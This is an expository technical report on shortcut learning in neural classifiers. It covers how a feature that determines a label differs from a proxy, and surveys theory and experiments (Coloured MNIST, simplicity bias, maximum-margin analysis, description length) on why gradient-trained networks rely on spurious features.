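# Telling a Feature That Determines the Label from a Shortcut That Only Accompanies It

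## What it means for a feature to determine a label

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine-learning systems in which a model gives right answers for a reason that holds only in its training data. It usually arises in classification, where a model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow". Developers collect labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model, nowadays usually a neural network, until its answers match the labels. Suppose that nearly all the cows in those photographs stand in green pasture and nearly all the camels in desert. A network that answers "cow" to green landscapes and "camel" to beige ones then matches almost every label, but it fails on a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) described this thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar case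 in medicine, which they reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, and their network learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the patient. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the network could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital and its usual rate of pneumonia, while learning little about the disease itself.

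In some tasks, one simple cue determines the label, and a network that relies on that cue has learned the task. The data alone often cannot show whether a cue determines the label or only accompanies it.

### One set of pictures, two tasks

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. A modified copy could contain only 3s and 7s, with every 3 coloured red and labelled 0, and every 7 coloured green and labelled 1. If the task is to name the digit, the label depends on the shape of the stroke, and a network that uses only colour will misclassify a green 3. If the task is to name the colour, the label depends on the ink, so the same network classifies the green 3 correctly and a network that uses stroke shape gets it wrong. The images and labels are the same in both cases, but the intended task and the inputs the system will later receive differ.

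Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, rendered ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with a hundred versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained networks to classify such images by shape, texture or colour, so colour determined the label for some networks and was irrelevant to it for the rest. In other versions of the data, they paired the values of two features, so that every triangle might be red, for example, and either feature alone predicted the label perfectly.

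The same reversal is possible with ordinary photographs. A common test set shows land birds and water birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds, and developers normally want the classifier to rely on the bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that someone might instead want to sort the pictures by habitat, in which case the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is misleading. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people are women. *DDB* (2025) treats hair colour as the feature that determines the label "blond" and gender as a feature that only accompanies it. If the same portraits were labelled by gender, gender would determine the label and hair colour would only accompany it.

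Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends as much on where the system will run as on the task. A cow detector that relies on grass works well as long as its photographs come from pastures. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined the treatment of spurious correlations in 287 papers and found that researchers rarely specify the conditions under which a model should work. Those conditions matter because a correlation may hold in another city but fail on another continent. No correlation holds under every conceivable change, so requiring reliability everywhere would rule them all out.

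### Features, proxies and environments

A *feature* is any property computable from an input, such as the colour of the ink, the presence of a word, or the outline of a bird. The *determinant* is the feature, or set of features, that fixes the correct label under the task as intended, wherever the system will run. A *proxy* correlates with the label without determining it. A *shortcut* is a proxy that a model relies on and that fails outside the training conditions. Grass is a proxy for cows even if no one trains a classifier, and it becomes a shortcut only when a classifier relies on it and fails to recognise cows that aren't on grass.

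*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates proxies by their origin. Water birds live near water, so a water background would accompany the label even in a perfect sample of the world. A photographer's signature that appears only on the water-bird pictures is an accident of collection, and more careful collection would remove it.

By these definitions, a proxy need not be simpler than the determinant. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) put three features into every image of a coloured-digit benchmark. The digit's shape determines the label, and its colour is a proxy that a network picks up easily. The third feature, a small watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns, is also a proxy, but a network can exploit it only by memorising the bank, so it is complicated if the bank is large.

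Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM: the algorithm looks for the model with the smallest average error on all the training examples together. *Risk* is expected error, and it depends on where the examples come from. An *environment* is a source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a year, in which the correlations between proxies and labels may differ from those elsewhere. For a model $f$ and a loss function $\ell$ that scores each answer, the risk in environment $e$ is

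$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where the input $X^e$ and the label $Y^e$ come from that environment. A developer usually cares about environments that supplied no training data as well. Error in conditions that differ from those of the training data is *out-of-distribution* error, and Arjovsky and colleagues measure it by the worst case:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

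The definition of a determinant depends heavily on $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, the set of environments in which the system has to work. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observe that if this set has no limits, then for any yes-or-no classifier it includes an environment where every label is the opposite of the classifier's answer, so every method has a worst-case error of 100%. The definition therefore needs at least a rough list of the conditions that "wherever the system will run" covers.

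Routine testing of a trained model does not cover those conditions. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part they set aside. Because the split is random, the proxies correlate with the labels to the same degree in both parts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. One could sort the pictures by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, so testing on held-out pictures of the same kind could not show which rule the network used. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters removed the link between location and category.

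*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models that have similar accuracy on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. It concludes that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose among them. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that did well on held-out X-rays from their own collection lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospital systems.

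### When a feature leaves nothing more to know

A feature is *sufficient* if, once you know it, nothing else in the input tells you any more about the label. With $\varphi(X)$ for the value of the feature on input $X$, the condition is

$$Y \perp X \mid \varphi(X),$$

which reads "$Y$ is independent of $X$ given $\varphi(X)$". *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) gives the equivalent form $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid \varphi(X))$: a forecast from the feature alone is as good as a forecast from the entire input. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves a third version, $I(\varphi(X); Y) = I(X; Y)$, where the mutual information $I$ measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The entire input is always sufficient, trivially, so the condition is interesting only when $\varphi$ is something small, like the colour of the ink.

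A feature can be sufficient for a label without predicting it perfectly. If annotators mislabel one picture in ten at random, no feature can predict their labels more than 90% of the time, but the determinant may still be sufficient, because nothing else in the picture helps predict the errors.

Sufficiency also depends on the distribution of the data. In the collection of red 3s and green 7s, colour and shape are each sufficient. If we add some green 3s and keep the digit as the label, colour is no longer sufficient. A shortcut can therefore be sufficient in the training data and nowhere else. Ahuja and colleagues call a determinant *fully informative* if it is sufficient in every environment, and *partially informative* if the input contains further information about the label in some environment.

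The original coloured MNIST, the benchmark of Arjovsky and colleagues, turns out to be of the partially informative kind. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Only after that did they choose the ink, so that it matched the flipped label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The ink therefore carries news of the flips, and the digit does not. Take the 90% environment, with both labels equally common. A digit from 5 to 9 on its own makes label 1 likely with probability 0.75. If the ink also points to 1, the probability rises to

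$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1} \approx 0.96,$$

and if the ink points to 0, it falls to 0.25. The best guess in training follows the ink whenever ink and digit disagree.

ERM networks learned much the same rule. Their accuracy was 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where a model that ignored colour could have reached 75%. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the benchmark to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In this version, the ERM predictor is wrong 90% of the time once the colour correlation flips.

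*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant in which the digit is fully informative, meaning that it determines the label exactly, while colour still matches the label at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three environments. Ahuja and colleagues think most datasets with human labels are like this, since people label the object and ignore its surroundings, except perhaps when the object is blurred.

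### Three meanings of "spurious"

Much of the literature uses *spurious* for what this report calls a *proxy* or *shortcut*, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call "spurious" and "shortcut" largely synonymous. But "spurious" has at least three meanings. In statistics, a correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if the feature has no causal effect on the label. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, call every correlation between a single feature and the label spurious in tasks that require understanding language.

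Of the machine learning papers Bell and Wang counted, 44% appeal to failure on new data when they call a correlation spurious, and only 4% appeal to causation, the statistical sense of the word. Their example shows why the intended sense matters. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both follow the phase of the moon. Lighting up the night would not change the tide, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it still predicts tides reliably.

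The sentence "the pizza was amazing", from Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), shows how reliability differs from the single-feature sense of *spurious*. Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a favourable review, and each correlation involves a single word. Only the correlation with "pizza" looks fragile, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can usefully define spuriousness without domain knowledge. From here on, *spurious* means unreliable where the system will run, unless otherwise stated.

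### Two binary features

A small example, which Ahuja and colleagues use in nearly this form, shows the whole difficulty. Feature A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label Y always equals A, in every environment. Feature B agrees with A in a share $p$ of cases, and $p$ may change from one environment to the next. A is the determinant, like the digit, and B is a proxy, like the ink. Together, A and B give four possible inputs.

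| A | B | Y | Share of cases at p = 0.9 | Share of cases at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0% |

At $p = 0.9$, the rule "answer A" is right in 100% of cases and the rule "answer B" in 90%. The rules differ only on the two bottom rows, the *conflicting examples*, where the determinant and the proxy point to different labels. About a hundred of every thousand training examples are conflicting. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this arrangement, with a perfect determinant and an imperfect proxy, one of the most canonical cases in the field. A is sufficient and carries one bit of information about the label, while B carries about 0.53 bits. In an environment where $p = 0.1$, "answer B" is right in 10% of cases.

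Whatever $p$ is, B provides no information about the label beyond what A provides, which makes the example awkward for some definitions of a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) requires a spurious feature to carry information about the target during training that the core feature, its term for the determinant, lacks. Colour in Coloured MNIST, with its flipped labels, meets that requirement. B does not, although a network can still rely on it.

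Now let $p = 1$. The conflicting rows disappear, the columns for A and B are identical, and both features are sufficient. Two binary features allow sixteen rules, and four of them fit perfectly: "answer A", "answer B", "answer 1 if both are 1" and "answer 1 if either is 1". These four differ only on inputs that never occur, so they have the same accuracy on the training data and on any held-out data from the same source, and more examples from that source would not separate them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, since a spurious correlation can be perfect.

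Real data can also lack conflicting examples by chance. If $p$ is 0.99, a sample of 100 examples contains no conflicting example with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and for 300 examples the probability is about 0.05. Data from several environments do not help either if $p$ is 1 in each of them. In all these cases, the examples are consistent with all four rules, so they do not determine which one a trained network learns.

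## Which feature a network uses when several fit the training data

When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one the network learns depends on the training algorithm. Nearly all neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. The weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers, start small and random. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A feature that quickly lowers the loss gains influence early, whether or not it determines the label. Once the loss is low, the weights change very little, so a feature the network isn't using by then may stay unused.

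### Two pictures in one image

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made each training image from an MNIST digit and a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Images labelled −1 contained a zero and a car, and images labelled 1 contained a one and a truck, so the digit and the vehicle each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained four image classifiers on 50,000 of these images. To find out which half a classifier relied on, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random, which broke that half's link to the label.

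When the digit was randomised, the networks' scores were unrelated to the label and their accuracy was about 50%, or chance. When the vehicle was randomised, the scores hardly changed and the networks still classified almost every image correctly. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from, so the photographs were not too hard for it. But when the digit was also present, all four networks ignored the vehicle. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the task, as with the red 3s and green 7s.

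*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest feature that fits the data. Shah and colleagues studied it with artificial data in which every input is a list of numbers, called coordinates. They considered a coordinate simpler if a classifier needs fewer thresholds to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. (Marty and colleagues measure simplicity by description length instead.) A *linear* coordinate needs only one threshold, because all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below. In a *slab* coordinate, positive and negative examples alternate in bands, so a classifier needs several. When the data had one linear coordinate and 249 slab coordinates with five bands each, all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the linear one.

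They also made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. The linear coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band coordinates still predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on only the banded coordinates reached 100% accuracy on test data. Networks trained on all the coordinates reached about 94% to 95%, and randomising all the banded coordinates barely changed their accuracy. This held after a search over the learning rate (the size of each step), the batch size (the number of examples behind each step) and two other settings. So a network can rely on a simple proxy instead of a feature that determines the label, even when this lowers its accuracy on data like its training data.

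For a network with one hidden layer, and data with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and otherwise pure noise, Shah and colleagues proved that after a few gradient steps the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the three-band one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The proof assumes a particular small random initialization, batches that make up a fixed fraction of the data, and at least on the order of $d^2$ examples. It covers only the beginning of training and compares a linear feature with a nonlinear one, so it does not explain why a network would fail to learn the better feature later, or why it would pick the worse of two linear features.

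### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature that the word "simple" tends to conflate. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Their experiments vary one while holding the other fixed.

Each artificial example starts from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the potential shortcut. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matches it at some rate between 50% and 90%. Multiplying each number by a scale factor and by its own fixed random direction in a 100-dimensional space gives two vectors, and their sum is the input. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

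Here even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut, because the core feature is wrong 10% of the time. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much a network relies on the shortcut and subtract how much the best possible classifier relies on it. They call the difference the *shortcut bias*, which ranges from −1 to 1. When both features were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in scale was large enough, they favoured the more available feature even when it was less predictive. In one of these runs the bias was 0.53. At a scale ratio of 64, with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, the bias grew as the network got deeper.

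The same happened with images. Each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and both colours helped predict the label. The size of a shape played the role of the scale factor. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour, and at a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that colour predicted the label less well. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects do, which may be part of the reason networks rely on backgrounds.

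Linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, were nearly unbiased. Hermann and colleagues support this with a proof, using several approximations, that a very wide two-layer network has the bias if it uses the standard ReLU nonlinearity but not if it is linear. When the classes overlap, as they do here, a single linear model fits best, and multiplying a coordinate by ten just divides its weight by ten. Scale therefore affects how fast training reaches that model but not which model it reaches. This reasoning fails when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, as it can when a feature determines the label perfectly and linearly, because many models then fit equally well.

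### A perfect determinant that loses to a weaker proxy

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built such a case. Each example has a label $y$, a proxy $z$ and 298 numbers of random noise:

$$y = \pm 1 \ \text{with equal probability}, \qquad z = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.9 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.1 \end{cases}, \qquad x = [\,10z,\ y,\ \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{298}\,].$$

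The noise values $\delta_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The second coordinate of the input is the label itself, so a model that puts weight only on that coordinate makes no errors in any environment and can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. As in the two-feature example, the proxy adds no information about the label beyond the determinant. Its only advantage is the scale factor of 10, which Puli and colleagues chose to imitate the common finding that networks learn shortcuts first.

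A linear model was trained by ordinary ERM on 1,000 of these examples and tested on 1,000 new ones in which the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the data, its accuracy was 100% on the training examples and below 40% on the test examples. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so training had not got stuck. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the proxy agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it conflicted, which averages to about 36% over the whole test set.

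The model still classified every conflicting training example correctly by using the noise in those examples. Why would training produce such an indirect solution when the second coordinate gives the label?

### Two features and no noise

The *margin* of an example is its label times the model's output, $y f(x)$. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident in that answer. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses makes the direction of the weight vector converge to that of the *maximum-margin solution*, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Which features the model uses therefore depends on which such vector is shortest.

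In the two-feature example, now with the determinant A and the proxy B coded as ±1, let $a$ be the contribution of A to the margin and $b$ the contribution of B when B agrees with the label. Examples where B agrees with the label require $a + b \geq 1$, and examples where it conflicts require $a - b \geq 1$. The smallest-norm solution to both is $a = 1$, $b = 0$, which uses only A, however strongly B correlates with the label, as long as there is at least one conflicting example. Without any, only the condition $a + b \geq 1$ remains, and the scales of the two features determine how much each contributes.

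| Conflicting examples in training | Scale of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Answer on a conflicting input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| None | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Follows B |
| At least one | 1 | 1 | 0 | Follows A |
| At least one | 10 | 1 | 0 | Follows A |

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, pointed out a problem with the usual explanation of why classifiers use the background to tell cows from camels. An example can have the same four groups as the photographs (cows on grass, cows on sand and so on) and still have a maximum-margin solution that ignores the background.

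Gradient descent does reach that solution, but extremely slowly. Suppose B has scale 1 and agrees with A in 90% of cases, and use the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$, which Nagarajan and colleagues analyse because it behaves much like the usual one. The first step moves the weight on A by an amount proportional to 1 and the weight on B by an amount proportional to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. This is where the model absorbs the correlation. The weight on B then rises until the pull of the ordinary examples balances the pull of the conflicting ones, while the weight on A keeps growing:

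$$w_B \to \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.10, \qquad w_A \approx \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;t\big) = \ln(0.6\,t),$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The ratio of B's weight to A's falls to 10% at about $t = 100{,}000$ and to 5% only at about $t = 6$ billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the general version for linear classifiers: reliance on the proxy shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and more slowly the stronger the correlation. In their own runs the proxy's share of the weights seemed simply to level off.

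The leftover weight on B does little harm in this small example, because A outweighs B from the first step and the model answers all four possible inputs correctly. B could cause an error only if it took much larger values after deployment. If B has scale 10, its contribution reaches 1.10 almost at once, and the model gets conflicting examples wrong until about $t = 3.3$, when A's contribution catches up. Whether a developer sees a shortcut then depends on when they stop training.

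Real networks show some of the same effect. Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced set of images in which a coloured line agreed with the label half the time, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Copying images does not change the maximum-margin solution, but a network trained on the set with copies still relied more on the line than one trained on the balanced set. The features a network uses therefore depend on the course of training as well as on the solution it approaches in the limit.

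### Why noise makes the shortcut cheap

Unlike the two-feature example, Puli's data include noise coordinates, and the noise changes which solution is shortest. Suppose only one of the 1,000 training examples is conflicting. A solution that uses only the determinant needs a weight of 1, so its squared length is 1.

Suppose the weight on the proxy is 0.2 and the weight on the determinant is 0, for a squared length of 0.04. With the scale factor of 10, the 999 ordinary examples have a margin of 2 and the conflicting one has a margin of −2. Weights on the 298 noise coordinates can correct the conflicting example if each is 3/298 times that example's noise value, multiplied by the sign of its label. The squares of 298 standard normal numbers add up to about 298, so these weights raise its margin by 3, from −2 to 1. They add only $9/298 \approx 0.03$ to the squared length. The other examples have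 unrelated noise, so their margins shift at random by about 0.17 and stay above 1.

This solution has a total squared length of 0.07, compared with 1 for the solution that uses the determinant. The maximum-margin solution is at least as short, so its weight on the determinant is at most $\sqrt{0.07} < 0.27$. The ordinary examples still need margins of 1 and their noise roughly averages out, so the proxy must supply most of the remaining margin. On a new conflicting example, the proxy favours the wrong label and the memorised noise doesn't help.

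Puli and colleagues prove this in general. With $n$ training examples, $k$ of them conflicting, $d$ coordinates and a scale factor $B$, the proxy contributes more than the determinant in the maximum-margin solution, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, if

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \geq C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k},$$

and $n$ is large enough, for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Each conflicting example gains margin in proportion to $d$ from its own noise, while the disturbance to any other example grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. With many conflicting examples the disturbances add up, which is why $d$ has to grow with $k$. The theorem also implies that accuracy on new conflicting examples is at or below 50%.

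The theorem assumes a linear model, a determinant and a proxy that each occupy one coordinate, and independent Gaussian noise. It does not require more weights than examples, which had been a common explanation for shortcuts. It also does not fully account for the experiment with 300 coordinates, which had about 100 conflicting examples. That number is right at the limit of the first condition, and the theorem does not specify the constants. Because convergence is so slow, some of the shortcut reliance after 50,000 passes may also be left over from early training. Puli and colleagues report the same pattern in neural networks and in models with a penalty on large weights.

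Ahuja and colleagues concluded that when one feature determines the label perfectly and linearly, ERM learns only that feature. Puli and colleagues attribute their different result to noise, which the data in the earlier analysis lacked. Photographs contain plenty of detail that can act as noise, so the noisy case is probably more relevant.

Nagarajan and colleagues arrive at a related account without separate noise coordinates. They took MNIST digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, applied a fixed random transformation that made the classes linearly separable, and appended a two-valued proxy for the label. The more strongly the proxy correlated with the label in training, the worse the maximum-margin classifier did when they reversed the proxy. A classifier needs longer weights to fit more images by shape, perhaps because a larger sample contains odder digits. The maximum-margin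 classifier keeps its weights as short as possible, so it relies on the proxy for the many images where the proxy matches the label and uses shape only for the few where it doesn't.

Let $r$ be the length needed for the conflicting images divided by the length needed for all the images. The weight on the proxy lies between $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$ and $1/r - 1$. At $r = 0.04$ the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the proxy lowers each margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. The result requires that the determinant fixes the label, has the same distribution in every environment, is independent of the proxy within each class, and occupies separate coordinates from the proxy.

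Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the proxy need not mean failure, and they give a case where a model with such a weight scores 100% on the test data. The two accounts agree that the maximum-margin solution can combine a simple rule for most examples with memorised exceptions, because it allows very unequal margins. A loss that enforces uniform margins prevents that combination in Puli's linear data.

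### When the network learns the proxy first

Two results from 2026 describe the speed of learning more exactly. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which the proxy gets ahead at the start:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the proxy agrees with the label, the same quantity as $p$ in the two-feature example. $\beta^s$ is the strength of the proxy and $\beta^c$ is the strength of the determinant, where a feature's strength is how strongly a training step on one example changes the output for another example that shares the feature. The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the agreeing share minus the conflicting share. The conflicting share is subtracted because those examples push the proxy's part of the network the opposite way.

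Suppose the proxy agrees with the label in 90% of cases and is twice as strong as the determinant, so $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta^s = 2$ and $\beta^c = 1$. Then $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) = 1.6$ exceeds $\beta^c = 1$, so the proxy's part of the output grows faster at first. Its initial rate is $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)/2 = 0.8$, and the determinant's is $\beta^c/2 = 0.5$. The two parts add up on an ordinary example, so the margin grows at 1.3. They oppose each other on a conflicting example, so the margin falls at 0.3, and for a while training makes the model worse than chance on such examples. To grow faster than the determinant's part, the proxy's part needs a proxy more than 1.25 times as strong at 90% agreement and more than five times as strong at 60%. A proxy of equal strength can at most tie, and only if it always agrees with the label.

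In a linear model, each feature's strength is the square of its scale, so we can compute the strengths from the data. In Puli's data, $\beta^s = 100$ and $\beta^c = 1$, so the two sides of the condition are 80 and 1, ignoring the noise, which the theorem does not cover. In the two-feature example with equal scales, they are 0.8 and 1, which matches the first gradient step worked out above. For a deep network on photographs, nobody knows the strengths in advance, and Fazla and Hashemi treat them as unknown.

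Their proof assumes an extremely wide network, separate sets of weights for the determinant and the proxy, and equal strengths across all examples, though they later relax the last assumption. The result covers only some initial stretch of training, so it doesn't establish which feature the network uses at the end. The two-feature example with scale 10 easily satisfies the condition, yet gradient descent still ends up relying on the determinant.

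Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, on the pictures of land birds and water birds. During training, they measured its output for the bird alone and for the background alone. For land birds on land, the output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

### A proof for a determinant that combines two inputs

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a nonlinear network through a whole training run in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all ±1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the proxy, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, called the conflicting examples. All the other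 values are noise.

The network has one hidden layer and is trained on fresh batches of data with the ordinary logistic loss. Without the proxy, it can learn XOR from only slightly more than $d$ examples. With the proxy, after as many training steps as XOR alone would need, the network has learned only the proxy, so its accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on conflicting ones as $d$ grows.

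Within the first few steps, the weights on the proxy come to match the output layer's weights in sign. They then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate but from a far smaller base, because a rule that needs two inputs together produces almost no gradient at the start. Once the proxy's weights are large, the ordinary examples have large margins and hardly contribute to the gradient. Because these examples make up nearly all the data, the gradient that would have taught the network XOR shrinks exponentially.

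The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so the share of conflicting examples tends to zero. It doesn't cover a dataset in which 5% of examples conflict however many inputs there are. LaBonte and Muthukumar study that case with simulations at $d = 100$ and a calculation for a single idealised neuron. With enough conflicting examples, the proxy's weights overshoot and then shrink. In the simulations, some neurons learned XOR at around step 500 while others kept the proxy, so the network used different neurons for the two features.

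The idealised calculation gives the time at which XOR overtakes the proxy:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial size of the XOR weights and time is again the learning rate times the number of steps. With $w_0 = 0.01$, XOR takes over at about 13 when 10% of examples conflict, at about 59 when 1% do, and at about 400 when 0.1% do. The trend is more believable than the numbers. In one simulated run at 10%, the XOR weights stayed suppressed throughout.

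### Batch size, noise and step size

Training settings also affect which feature a network uses, though the evidence on how is mixed. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on Coloured MNIST and found that they learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches reduced that reliance. Their theory makes a stronger claim, that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut while small random batches favour the determinant. But it assumes that the network contains separate subnetworks for the two features and that each example trains mainly one of them.

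Small batches are not much of a safeguard. Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search over settings, and the networks still relied on the noisy linear feature. The learning rate and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, may matter more. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that different combinations of the two changed ERM's accuracy on the worst-performing of the four hair-colour and gender groups by more than 20 percentage points. Their best run used a larger learning rate and peaked after only 13 passes through the data, when the loss was still around 0.4 and about the same for ordinary examples and those that conflict with the shortcut. They think the large steps kept the margins from growing far enough for the shortcut to give an advantage.

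## When a preference for simple features helps and when it hurts

A network's preference for simple features helps when the simplest feature determines the label and hurts when that feature is a shortcut. Marty and colleagues describe both outcomes with one formula that weighs a rule's complexity against its prediction error. The balance between the two depends on the number of training examples.

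### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

The formula comes from the *minimum description length* principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the labels and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. MNIST has 60,000 training images and ten digits, so sending each label separately takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits per label, or about 199,000 bits in total.

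The sender can do better if both sides share a rule that predicts labels from images. A label to which the rule $p$ gives probability $p(y \mid x)$ costs $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. (This is the usual training loss, measured in bits.) But the receiver doesn't have the rule at the start, so the sender has to transmit that too. For $N$ examples, the expected total is

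$$L(p) + N\,\big[H + k(p)\big].$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. $H$ is the uncertainty per label that even the best possible prediction would leave, and $k(p)$ is the number of bits per label that the rule wastes on top of that. Since $H$ is the same for every rule, it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is

$$\text{cost}_N(p) = L(p) + N\,k(p).$$

Marty and colleagues model a trained network as a learner that ends up with the lowest-cost rule. The cost of a rule $p$ is a straight line in $N$ that starts at $L(p)$ and has slope $k(p)$. An elaborate, accurate rule starts higher than a crude one but climbs more slowly.

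### Measuring how complicated a rule is

Writing out a network's weights is a poor way to measure $L(p)$. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses as a comparison an MNIST network whose weights take more than 8.6 million bits to store as 32-bit numbers, over 40 times as many bits as sending the labels with no network. The paper uses *prequential coding* instead.

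The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. The sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed. Both train on those labels, which keeps their networks identical, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block in fewer bits. They train again on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until all the labels are sent. The receiver ends up with all the labels and the trained network without being sent any weights. This compressed the labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100 on MNIST and from 166,000 to 45,300 on CIFAR-10.

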